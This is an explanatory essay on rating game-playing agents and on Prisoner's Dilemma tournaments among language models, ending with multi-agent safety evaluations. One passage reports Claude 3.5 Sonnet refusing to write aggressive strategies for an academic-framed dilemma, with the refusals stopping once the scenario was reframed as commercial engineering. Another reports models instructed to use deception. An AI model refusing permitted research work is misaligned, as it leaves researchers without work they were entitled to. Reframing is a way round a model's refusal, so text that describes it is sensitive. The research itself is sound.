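When entrants are ranked by average points, anyone who changes the mix of entrants can change the winner. In the field of Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, adding a second copy of Tit for Tat moved Always Defect from first place to last. Researchers who compare game-playing AI programs have the same problem, because they often test many near-identical versions of one program against each other. From 2018 they developed ratings that stay the same when someone adds a copy of an entrant, a property they call clone invariance. The economist Nicolaus Tideman, whose program came second in Axelrod's first tournament, had defined a similar property for voting rules in 1987.

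### Elo ratings and their two faults

Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system for chess. It gives each player one number and uses the difference between two players' numbers to predict who will win:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

In the Elo system, a player with a 200-point lead has a predicted 76% chance of winning. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − predicted probability), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player with a 76% chance gains about 8 points for winning and drops about 24 for losing. The ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number.

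Elo ratings assume that skill is transitive, meaning that if A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, then A is likely to beat C. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, tested this assumption on eight Go programs. Three of them formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network, another that relied on its policy network, and an older program called Zen.

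| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version vs policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version vs Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen vs value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. No set of ratings could get all three right, because the programs beat each other in a cycle and ratings can only place them in order. Balduzzi and colleagues also tried a version of Elo that gives each program two extra numbers to represent cycles. This version gave the right favourite in every pairing, but it does not produce a single ranking.

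The second fault is that copies distort the ratings. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors gets a high Elo rating if enough scissors players join the tournament (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*).

Copies can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each, Elo gives A about a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B, that falls to about 63%, even though A still beats C 90% of the time, because the ratings are now fitted mostly to close games against B.

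### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rating called Nash averaging, which weights opponents by how much they matter in a game played over the results table. It has four steps:

1. Convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). An even match gives 0, a 99% win rate gives 4.6, and the loser of that match gets −4.6.
2. Treat the table as a game between two people. Each picks an agent, or a lottery over agents, and the first person's payoff is the log-odds that their agent wins. The second person's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign.
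3. Find a Nash equilibrium, which here means a lottery that no agent beats on average. If there are several, take the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its weight most evenly. There is always exactly one.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that lottery. The best possible rating is zero.

Their main example is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three average zero. If someone adds a second copy of C, A scores 0 against itself, 4.6 against B and −4.6 against each C, for an average of −1.15. B now beats two opponents, so its average rises to +1.15.

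| Agent | Plain average, one C | Plain average, two Cs | Equilibrium weight, one C | Equilibrium weight, two Cs | Nash average, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1.15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 each | 1/3 | 1/6 each | 0 |

The equilibrium divides C's third between the two copies, so the other agents face the same mix of play as before. Elo has the same fault as the plain average. For a cycle with 90% win rates, Balduzzi and colleagues report that a second C moves B from 0 to +63 and A from 0 to −63. (Solving the Elo formula exactly gives 72 rather than 63.)

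Weak opponents also lose their influence. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that agent. Each agent's rating then depends only on how it does against that one, so beating weak opponents doesn't raise it. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that researchers can therefore include every agent they have without first deciding which ones are redundant.

Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging to choose opponents for testing simulated soccer players. They applied it to ten trained teams that had played a million matches against one another. It gave weight to only three teams, which formed a cycle, and those three became the fixed opponents for later tests.

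But the weights can jump after a tiny change in the data. In an example adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.5), B beats C equally often, and A and C are almost even. If C is slightly ahead of A, the equilibrium puts nearly half its weight on each of them. B's losses to A cancel its wins over C, so B's rating is zero, the same as the others'. If A is slightly ahead instead, all the weight goes to A, and B's rating drops to −1.5. A few games between A and C can therefore decide whether B ties for first or finishes far behind in last place. This matters in practice because researchers usually have to estimate win rates from a sample of games, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out.

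### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma needs something else

Nash averaging works only when one side's gain is the other's loss. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can both earn 600 points or both earn 200. An organiser could convert the results to wins and losses, or to differences in points, but Always Defect would then get the top rating in any tournament without noise, because no opponent can outscore it within a match.

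Using the points themselves creates another problem, because a game that is not zero-sum can have several equilibria and the ratings depend on which one the organiser chooses. In 200-round matches, everyone playing Always Defect is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing Tit for Tat. Always Defect gets the highest rating under the first and the lowest under the second. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also impractical for large games that are not zero-sum.

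### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, avoided choosing an equilibrium by simulating evolution instead. Their method resembles the Moran process, but with new strategies occasionally appearing. Each player in the game has its own population, and everyone in a population uses the same strategy until a single newcomer tries another. The newcomer's strategy takes over with probability

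(1 − e^(−αd)) ÷ (1 − e^(−mαd)),

where m is the size of the population, d is how much more the newcomer earns than the others, and α sets how strongly selection favours higher payoffs. If d is zero, the probability is 1/m. When α is large, better strategies nearly always take over and worse ones almost never do. A strategy's score is the share of time that the population spends using it. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

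α-Rank always gives a single answer, and it handles games with more than two players. Omidshafiei and colleagues used it for poker with three and four. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) still builds on it.

It is not clone invariant, however. In the cycle of A, B and C, a single population spends a third of its time on each strategy when α is large. Adding a second C means two kinds of newcomer can displace A, so each spell of A lasts half as long. The population then spends 40% of its time on B and 20% on each of A and the two Cs. The extra C makes B look best, as it did with plain averaging.

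In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, α-Rank can also reward Always Defect, the strategy most people would least like to see win. In one example, two populations play 200-round matches with Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate and Always Defect available, and both start with Tit for Tat. Always Cooperate can take over one population by chance, and Always Defect then takes over the other, which is the indirect invasion García and van Veelen described. The first population now earns nothing by cooperating, so it switches to Always Defect too. Any newcomer then earns less, so when α is large both populations stay with Always Defect and it gets the whole score. Under the replicator rule, which introduces no newcomers, Tit for Tat ended up with 79% of the same field.

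### Deviation ratings

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, instead based ratings on an equilibrium in which the players can coordinate. It is as if a referee draws a strategy for each player from a joint distribution that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player can either agree to use whatever the referee assigns or commit to one fixed strategy. If nobody can expect to gain by committing, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. These equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but there are usually many, so the method chose the most evenly spread one. Adding a copy of a strategy changes which distribution is the most even, so the ratings can change.

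Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, solved this by choosing the ratings directly instead of choosing an equilibrium first. A strategy's deviation rating is the number of points a player would gain by committing to it, which is zero or negative at equilibrium. The method finds the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the rating of the strategy that offers that gain, then repeats this for the remaining strategies. Each step is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. A copied strategy offers the same gain as the original, so adding it does not change the ratings. Marris and colleagues describe this as the first clone-invariant rating for games with any number of players and any payoffs.

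We can work out the deviation ratings for the three-strategy Prisoner's Dilemma and compare them with average points.

| | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points, one Tit for Tat | 466 | 400 | **468** |
| Average points, two Tit for Tats | **500** | 450 | 402 |
| Deviation rating, either field | **−67** | −133 | **−67** |

Adding a second Tit for Tat reverses the ranking by average points but does not change the deviation ratings. The tradeoff for this stability is that the ratings produce no clear winner, since Tit for Tat and Always Defect tie.

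The distribution behind the tie is also odd. In about a third of matches, the referee assigns Tit for Tat to both players. In the rest, the referee assigns Always Cooperate to one player and Always Defect to the other, with equal odds of either role. Players who follow their assignments average 534 points, while those who commit to Tit for Tat or Always Defect average 467. This is a valid equilibrium, but few real fields of players have a referee to arrange for them to take turns being exploited.

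Always Cooperate accounts for a third of the play in this equilibrium, even though it scores no higher than Tit for Tat against any opponent. Removing it raises the ratings of Tit for Tat and Always Defect from −67 to about −1, though the two still tie. So a weak entrant can still affect the ratings when payoffs are not zero-sum.

Ties are common with this method. Marris and colleagues applied it to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, using data from August 2024. They set up a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses a task that separates them. Four models from four companies tied for first place, each because it was especially good at a different task. Marris and colleagues consider the tie a strength, since no model was best at everything. A user who cares mainly about one task would need more than the rating to choose among the four.

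### Counting votes instead of points

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each task or match as a voter that ranks the agents, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. The evaluator does not have to put scores from different tasks on a common scale, and can give some tasks more votes than others. Some voting rules are also clone invariant, including the one they favour, maximal lotteries. It solves a zero-sum game much like the one in Nash averaging, but uses the margins between votes instead of log-odds.

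In voting theory, candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, so slightly altered versions of one program can count as clones too.

This protection applies only to candidates, not to voters. If each opponent in a tournament ranks the entrants by how many points they score against it, a team that enters 28 helpers casts 28 votes. Lanctot and colleagues deliberately count repeated tasks more than once so that evaluators can give a task more weight by repeating it. This is a serious weakness in a tournament that allows coordinated multiple entries.

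Voting also discards the size of each lead. The 287-point gap in the matches against Graaskamp's program decided Axelrod's first tournament, but as a vote it would count the same as a one-point lead.

Clone invariance also does not make a method better at predicting results. Lanctot and colleagues used part of a dataset of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, to predict how players would finish in the rest. The best predictor was Copeland's method, which mainly counts how many rivals each player beats head to head. It did significantly better than Elo, but it is not clone invariant.

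### Choosing the opponents that count

Clone invariance prevents duplicate entrants from changing the ratings, but the ratings still depend on which distinct entrants took part. In the cycle above, Nash averaging rates A, B and C at zero, however many copies of C enter. If C had never entered, A would still be rated zero, but B would be rated −4.6.

Balduzzi and colleagues also used Nash averaging to rate agents on Atari video games, with one side choosing the agents and the other choosing the hardest games for them. Across 20 agents and 54 games, human players tied with the best programs under this method, although several programs had much higher plain averages than the humans. The researchers concluded that the set of games favoured skills that computers already had.

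Lanctot and colleagues found that, with eight programs, the method put all its weight on only four of the 54 games. When they added human players and an agent that moved at random, all the weight again fell on four games, but only *Breakout* was in both sets.

Nash averaging had a similar problem on AgentBench, which tested 25 language models on eight tasks. It put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and the rest on household tasks. This left GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. That ranking might suit someone who expects an adversary to choose the tasks, but it is of little use to someone who wants help with all eight.

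Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control away from the user and that its adversarial view is not always appropriate. It suits games like poker or robot soccer, where opponents look for weaknesses and choose whatever beats them. But many agents will meet opponents that nobody selected to defeat them. A round-robin average that weights each opponent by how often the agent is likely to meet it is more useful for these agents, because it gives the score they can expect. If half the opponents an agent meets will be copies of Tit for Tat, a rating that ignores copies leaves out information the user needs.

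The future field may be unknown, and an organiser can choose expected shares that favour a particular entrant. But averaging over whoever entered also assumes a particular field, one that nobody chose and that a team can distort with extra entries. If the organiser publishes the expected shares alongside the pair scores, others can substitute their own shares and see whether the winner changes. A clone-invariant rating provides a further check. If an agent leads under both the stated shares and the clone-invariant rating, duplicated entries are unlikely to explain its lead. If the two disagree, the pair scores show which opponents are responsible. The organisers of the Concordia contest for AI agents later compared several ranking methods on the same results.

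## 2025 and 2026: Tournaments among language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can enter a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in two ways. An organiser can ask the model for a move in every round, or ask it to write a complete strategy before play begins. Researchers have run evolutionary tournaments of both kinds. They face the same design choices as Axelrod, and must also decide how to word the prompt that instructs the model.

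### Models that choose every move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments that included language models. Six started with the same mix of 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. Two of these six tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), and the other four used GPT-4o mini (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025).

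Before each move, the model received a prompt containing the standard payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round. The prompt included instructions to maximise its total score and explain its reasoning before choosing. After each round-robin, successful types gained copies. The tournament stopped after five generations.

The chance that a match ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, giving a continuation probability (w) of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Tit for Tat is a best reply to itself only when w is at least 2/3, so a player facing it scores best by cooperating in the first two conditions but not in the third.

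| Chance of ending each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 | All tied at 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |

The Bayesian strategy estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to the most likely one. It did best in long matches, while Gemini did best in very short ones. In one explanation from the 75% tournament, the OpenAI model mentioned the high chance of the match ending but still chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust".

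Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts to its circumstances and that the OpenAI model is more rigid. The cooperation rates support this for these two models, but the 75% tournament was a narrow test because its matches averaged only 1.3 rounds. Three-quarters of all rounds were opening rounds, so scores depended almost entirely on the first move. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which also opens with a defection, had almost as many copies as Gemini in the third generation (seven to eight). Tit for Tat and Generous Tit for Tat died out at the same time as the OpenAI model, so readiness to retaliate would not have saved it.

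### How a small difference in scores became a rout

Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move in the 75% tournament and the OpenAI model averaged 2.171. These averages are close because they cover different generations. The OpenAI model played only in the first two generations, when many opponents still opened with cooperation. Gemini also played in the last two, when only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat were left and nearly every round was a mutual defection worth 1 point. If Gemini always defected and the OpenAI model always cooperated, their expected averages in the first generation were about 3.7 and 2.3.

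The replacement rule then enlarged this early lead:

next number of copies = current number × (type's average score ÷ mean score of all types)².

Because the rule squares relative scores, a type that scores 20% above the mean grows by 44%. The organisers rounded each result to a whole number. If the total came to more than 24, they removed copies of the lowest-scoring type until none remained, then moved on to the next lowest.

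This trimming can eliminate a type that did only moderately badly. Without it, a type with two copies would lose both at once only if it scored less than half the mean. But Gradual and Prober, two of the classic strategies, both went from two copies to none after the first generation, when Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat doubled to four copies each and made the population four agents too large. The OpenAI model lost both of its copies in the next update, probably also because of trimming.

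Rounding has the opposite effect when scores are close, because it can stop the population from changing at all.

| Current copies | Score needed to gain a copy | Score at which a copy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% above the mean | 29% below |
| 2 | 12% above | 13% below |
| 4 | 6% above | 6% below |
| 8 | 3% above | 3% below |

In the 25% tournament with the newer models, all 12 types kept exactly two copies throughout. This shows only that no type's score was far enough from the mean to change its rounded count, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call the condition an "equilibrium sweet spot". Without rounding, a type that scored 10% above the mean every time would have more than doubled over the four updates. The table also shows that a type grows more easily once it has grown, which favours any type that is lucky early.

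Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so they could not measure how much luck affected the final counts. In a second tournament with a 10% chance of ending, they added a Random agent in every generation. Their population table shows Gemini finishing with three copies and the OpenAI model with two, the reverse of the first 10% tournament, although their text gives the count as four to two. They treat this result as evidence that Gemini adapts better to noise, but a difference of one copy in one run is very weak evidence either way.

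The seventh tournament used four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku (2024), the Bayesian strategy and Random. Gemini and the Bayesian strategy finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, partly because their opponents were so cooperative.

After a round in which only the opponent defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, the OpenAI model 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude finished ahead of the OpenAI model despite being more forgiving, but the only type in this field that regularly defected without provocation was Random, which had died out by the fourth generation.

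### Models that write whole strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models for complete strategies instead of single moves. They cited earlier evidence that models choosing move by move can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying them. Researchers can also inspect and test a written strategy before anyone uses it.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024) each wrote descriptions of 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. GPT-4o then turned all the descriptions into code. Each agent in the tournament had an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and it drew one of the 25 matching strategies for every match. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, either without noise or with a 10% chance that each move would flip.

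Populations of 12 agents then evolved by a Moran process until one attitude had taken over. Each population started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically, usually cooperating first and then playing much like Tit for Tat, so the "equal" start had eight agents that reciprocated and four that were aggressive.

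Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each condition had 500 runs instead of 100. With the default prompt, the aggressive strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over in the following shares of runs.

| Aggressive agents at the start | No noise | 10% noise | If no attitude had an advantage |
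|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 2% | 24% | 33% |
| 8 of 12 | 12% | 60% | 67% |

Aggression did worse than chance in all four conditions, although it came close with noise and an aggressive majority. Its rise from 2% to 60% does not make it a winning strategy, because the neutral benchmark also rose, from 33% to 67%, when the number of aggressive agents at the start doubled.

The payoffs explain the noiseless results. Aggressive agents earned only 1.00 point a round against each other, while cooperative agents earned 2.98 against each other. When the two types met, each earned 1.89, so aggression brought no advantage there either. If we treat cooperative and neutral agents as one type and put these averages into the Moran formula, aggression should take over in about 2% of runs from the equal start and 13% from the aggressive majority, which almost exactly matches the simulations. Anyone with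 the payoff table can therefore estimate the result for a different starting mix without rerunning the simulations.

Aggression was a more serious threat in the populations using GPT-4o's default strategies. An aggressive agent earned 1.81 points a round against another aggressive agent, while a cooperative agent earned only 1.55, so aggression was the best reply to aggression. With eight aggressive agents among 12, the average payoffs give both sides almost exactly the same score, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, about what chance would produce. It took over in only 14% of runs from the equal start.

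### What noise did to the cooperative advantage

Noise raised the rate of aggressive takeovers for all 12 combinations of model and prompt that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. With an equal start, the average rate rose from 13% to 29%, and with an aggressive majority at the start, it rose from 42% to 64%. The averages with noise are close to the neutral benchmarks of 33% and 67%, so noise mostly removed the disadvantage of being aggressive and seldom made aggression an advantage.

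The earlier payoffs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how this can happen. In an equal starting population with the default prompt, aggressive agents averaged about 1.5 points a round with or without noise, while noise cut the average for cooperative agents from 2.4 to 1.9. When two cooperative agents met, they averaged 2.07 points, less than the 2.25 that two Random players earn. The cooperative agents often failed to recover from accidental defections, a problem that Generous Tit for Tat had largely solved for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in the 1980s.

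Gemini 2.5 Flash was the clearest exception. With noise and an aggressive majority, its aggressive strategies took over in 77% of runs under one prompt and 73% under another. Zúñiga Bolívar counts these as the only two combinations above 67%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 70% under one prompt in the results table. The difference between 70% and 67% is small enough to be chance.

### How prompt wording changes the result

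The three prompt styles all asked for the same kinds of strategy. The default prompt described the game directly. "Refine" asked the model to criticise its first strategy and rewrite it. "Prose" described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols. The table shows how often aggression took over without noise when it started with a majority of eight. The neutral benchmark is again 67%.

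| Model | Default | Prose | Refine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% | 32% |
| Average | 24% | 51% | 51% | |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with which company made the model. In this condition, though, the averages differ by 28 percentage points between prompt styles and by 21 between models. Changing the prompt shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's result by 47 points, more than any difference between models given the same prompt.

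A higher takeover rate does not always mean a worse outcome, because the prompt also changes what "aggressive" strategies do. With the Refine prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points a round when playing one another, compared with 1.00 with the default prompt, because they cooperated much more. The takeover rate was almost five times as high with Refine, but the expected score fell only from about 2.7 points a round to 2.6. This expected score is an average across the possible final populations, weighted by how often each occurred.

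Comparisons between models call for caution for two reasons. Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of strategies for each combination of model and prompt, so the 500 runs reduce the effect of chance on the Moran process but not on which strategies the model wrote. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so differences in coding ability may be mistaken for differences in attitude. Willis and colleagues avoided the second problem in 2025 by using GPT-4o to code all the strategies.

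Researchers also choose prompts in ways that readers may overlook. For *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. They then tested language models against 240 classical strategies, in matches that had either a known length of 50 rounds or a 5% chance of ending after each round. A consistent prompt makes results easier to repeat, but another reasonable prompt might consistently give a different result.

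Singh and colleagues report that the models matched or beat the best classical strategies, partly because they won more matches. Tit for Tat can never win a match, so comparing wins is weak evidence about points. Some of the study's payoffs are also hard to interpret. Models reportedly cooperated 81.4% of the time against fixed-strategy opponents and earned 4.25, but a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points a round.

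### Familiarity with the game

Language models have read about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may do well by recalling well-known advice. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such recall was of limited use in their tournaments because matches ended at random and the models sometimes faced other language models. They also examined a sample of the models' nearly 32,000 explanations and found that most of the sample referred to the length of the match or the opponent's behaviour.

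This is good evidence that the models' output took account of the situation, but it does not rule out that they were recalling published work. The prompts gave the standard payoffs and the exact chance of ending, and defecting when few rounds are likely to remain is standard advice in the literature. The models' explanations are also weak evidence of what caused their choices, since in the 10% tournaments Gemini cooperated 87% of the time when it mentioned the time horizon and 85% when it didn't.

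The Prose prompt did little to disguise the game. Willis and colleagues found that models given this prompt still wrote strategies typical of game theory, and a second prompt described the actual game and asked the model to adapt its strategy to it. For GPT-4o, Prose lowered the rate of aggressive takeovers from a majority of eight, which was 35% compared with 66% without it, but it raised the rate for all four models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested later.

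The story used to disguise a dilemma can affect whether a model agrees to write a strategy. In an early version of one scenario, academic researchers could share their findings with a colleague or hide them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues moved the same dilemma to commercial engineering.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested recognition more directly. They showed models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against Always Cooperate. OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) was right 87.6% of the time with the original code, 88.0% when they hid the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The model evidently did not depend on familiar names, but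 it may still have recognised the structure of well-known strategies, since Tit for Tat takes only a few lines of code.

Differences in familiarity with a game can also distort comparisons between models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, warn that a game may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's. Their experiments used the Donor Game, in which players decide how much to give to others.

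### Hundreds of agents and the apparent conflict over newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar found that newer models kept the cooperative tendency of their predecessors. Three months earlier, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that newer models tended to produce worse group outcomes when agents put their own gain first. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

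| | Two-player experiments | Experiment with hundreds of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Three games for larger groups |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 20 |
| Evolving population | 12 agents using one model | 512 agents using six models |
| Attitudes at an equal start | One-third aggressive | Half exploitative |
| Replacement | One agent at a time, no mutation | Most agents in each generation, 10% mutation |
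| Main outcome | Which attitude takes over | Group welfare and which type spreads |

One of the three group games was a public goods game. Each player either keeps one point or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. Everyone earns 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A contributor gets back half a point from their own contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Larger groups make defection more tempting and also harder to punish, because a player who withholds a contribution hurts the cooperators as well as the defectors, whereas Tit for Tat in a two-player match punishes only the player who defected.

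The study compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini (all 2025) with DeepSeek R1 (2025), Llama 3.1 70B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023). When every agent in the public goods game used an exploitative strategy written by Claude, the group earned the minimum possible. DeepSeek's exploitative strategies still produced good outcomes. But some of the older models' better results came from failing to follow instructions. Mistral, for example, wrote almost the same strategies whether it was asked for exploitative or collective ones.

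The two-player results suggest that the findings are compatible. With the default prompt, two of GPT-4o's aggressive agents earned 1.81 points a round against each other, while two of GPT-5.4 Mini's earned 1.02. The score fell from 1.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive agents to 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The newer models wrote more thoroughly aggressive strategies, so a population using only those strategies does worse. In the two-player game, this also makes aggression less likely to spread, because aggressive agents do badly against one another and reciprocators can refuse to cooperate with them. But in a large group, exploitative agents still benefit from whatever the others contribute.

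This explanation fits the payoffs, but no experiment has isolated it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception because its aggressive agents earned 1.99 from each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model in both studies. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the selection process or population size may explain the studies' conflicting results. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) also treats group size as a separate factor, in a simple coordination game.

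Willis and colleagues then let users of all six models switch to whatever was earning more. With groups of 64, exploitative strategies were the most common type at the end of every run in all three games. With groups of four, collective strategies came out ahead in every run of a game about sharing a limited resource, but exploitative ones did so in the other two.

A revised version of the study changed the models, the prompts and the way users switched. It compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini (both 2026). Selfish strategies still held between 80% and 92% of the population in groups of 64, but the winning model changed. Claude's exploitative strategies had come first in all 100 runs of the public goods game with groups of 64. In one version of the new simulation, its selfish strategies held only 6% of the population, while GPT-5.4 Mini's held 66%.

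The revision also tested whether single words mattered, by having the models write strategies for four words meant to encourage cooperation: "altruistic", "benevolent", "prosocial" and "collective". In the shared-resource game, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for the other three words. The first version had used "collective" as its term for the cooperative attitude.

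Some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies also depended on assumptions about their opponents. In a game where half the group had to contribute to avert a disaster, these strategies relied on players taking turns according to a fixed rota, although the prompt had ruled this out. Other agents had no such rota, so the strategies treated them as cheats and stopped cooperating. Outcomes were catastrophic in groups of 16 or more.

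### Programs that can read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's code before choosing a move. This makes stable cooperation possible even in a single round. Suppose a program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 points each, without first using moves as a handshake to identify each other. A player who switches to different code meets defection and earns at most 1 point, so neither player can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

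Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2 (2025) write and rewrite such programs over ten stages. Each stage was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and each copy could read its opponent's code from the previous stage before writing a new program. The researchers gave each copy one of three goals: maximise points, maximise points without deception or exploitation, or use deception where it helps. The copies told to use deception tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outscore them.

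They also let populations with these three goals evolve, and report that the agents reached approximate program equilibria. Because the programs can respond to one another's code, the other entrants affect what each one does even before the first move. A rating from such a tournament therefore also depends on who can read whose code.

### Tests of newer models

More recent experiments have also used fixed pairings. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) uses 20-round matches to compare older models, including GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 (both 2025) and Claude 4.6 (2026), which can reason at length before answering. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) pairs GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (both 2026) with each other and with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B (both 2025). The models played a collective-risk dilemma, in which players must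 contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and they cooperated without adapting.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) separates two effects of changing a prompt, which a single tournament score combines. It tests DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (all 2025) in ten-round matches, with 30 runs per condition. Each model first plays the fixed strategies Tit for Tat, Random, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, so a change in the prompt can affect only the model's side of the match. Two agents with matching configurations then play each other, so the change affects both players at once.

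## 2021 to 2026: Choosing the other agents in multi-agent safety evaluations

Evaluators can give every AI model the same questions when they test the safety of models one at a time. When agents interact, an agent's results also depend on the agents around it, so evaluators must choose a background population for the focal agent, the one they are testing. Axelrod left that choice to the people who entered his contests, but safety evaluators have to choose deliberately because a company may rely on the results when deciding whether to deploy the agent.

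### What each background population can hide

Evaluators can test an agent alongside copies of itself, scripted partners that follow fixed rules, rival models, or exploiters, which are agents trained to do as well as possible against particular opponents. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested five models with copies, scripted partners and rival models in the same game, so its results show what a test with only one of these three types would have missed.

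Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In every round, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe may destroy all their savings, with a probability stated in the prompt. To reach the target with equal contributions, each player must put in an average of 2 units a round, or 20 in total.

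Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, and so did six copies of Grok 4.20, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish them. But the Grok agents kept contributing to a pool that was already full, and ended with an average of 5 units each, compared with 20 for the Gemini agents.

The Gemini groups also had no surplus to cover a missed contribution. Replacing one of the six Gemini agents with Qwen3-235B cut the success rate from 100% to 37% (11 of 30 games). Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool short at 118. A test using only copies of Gemini could not have revealed this weakness, because no Gemini agent stopped contributing in the last round.

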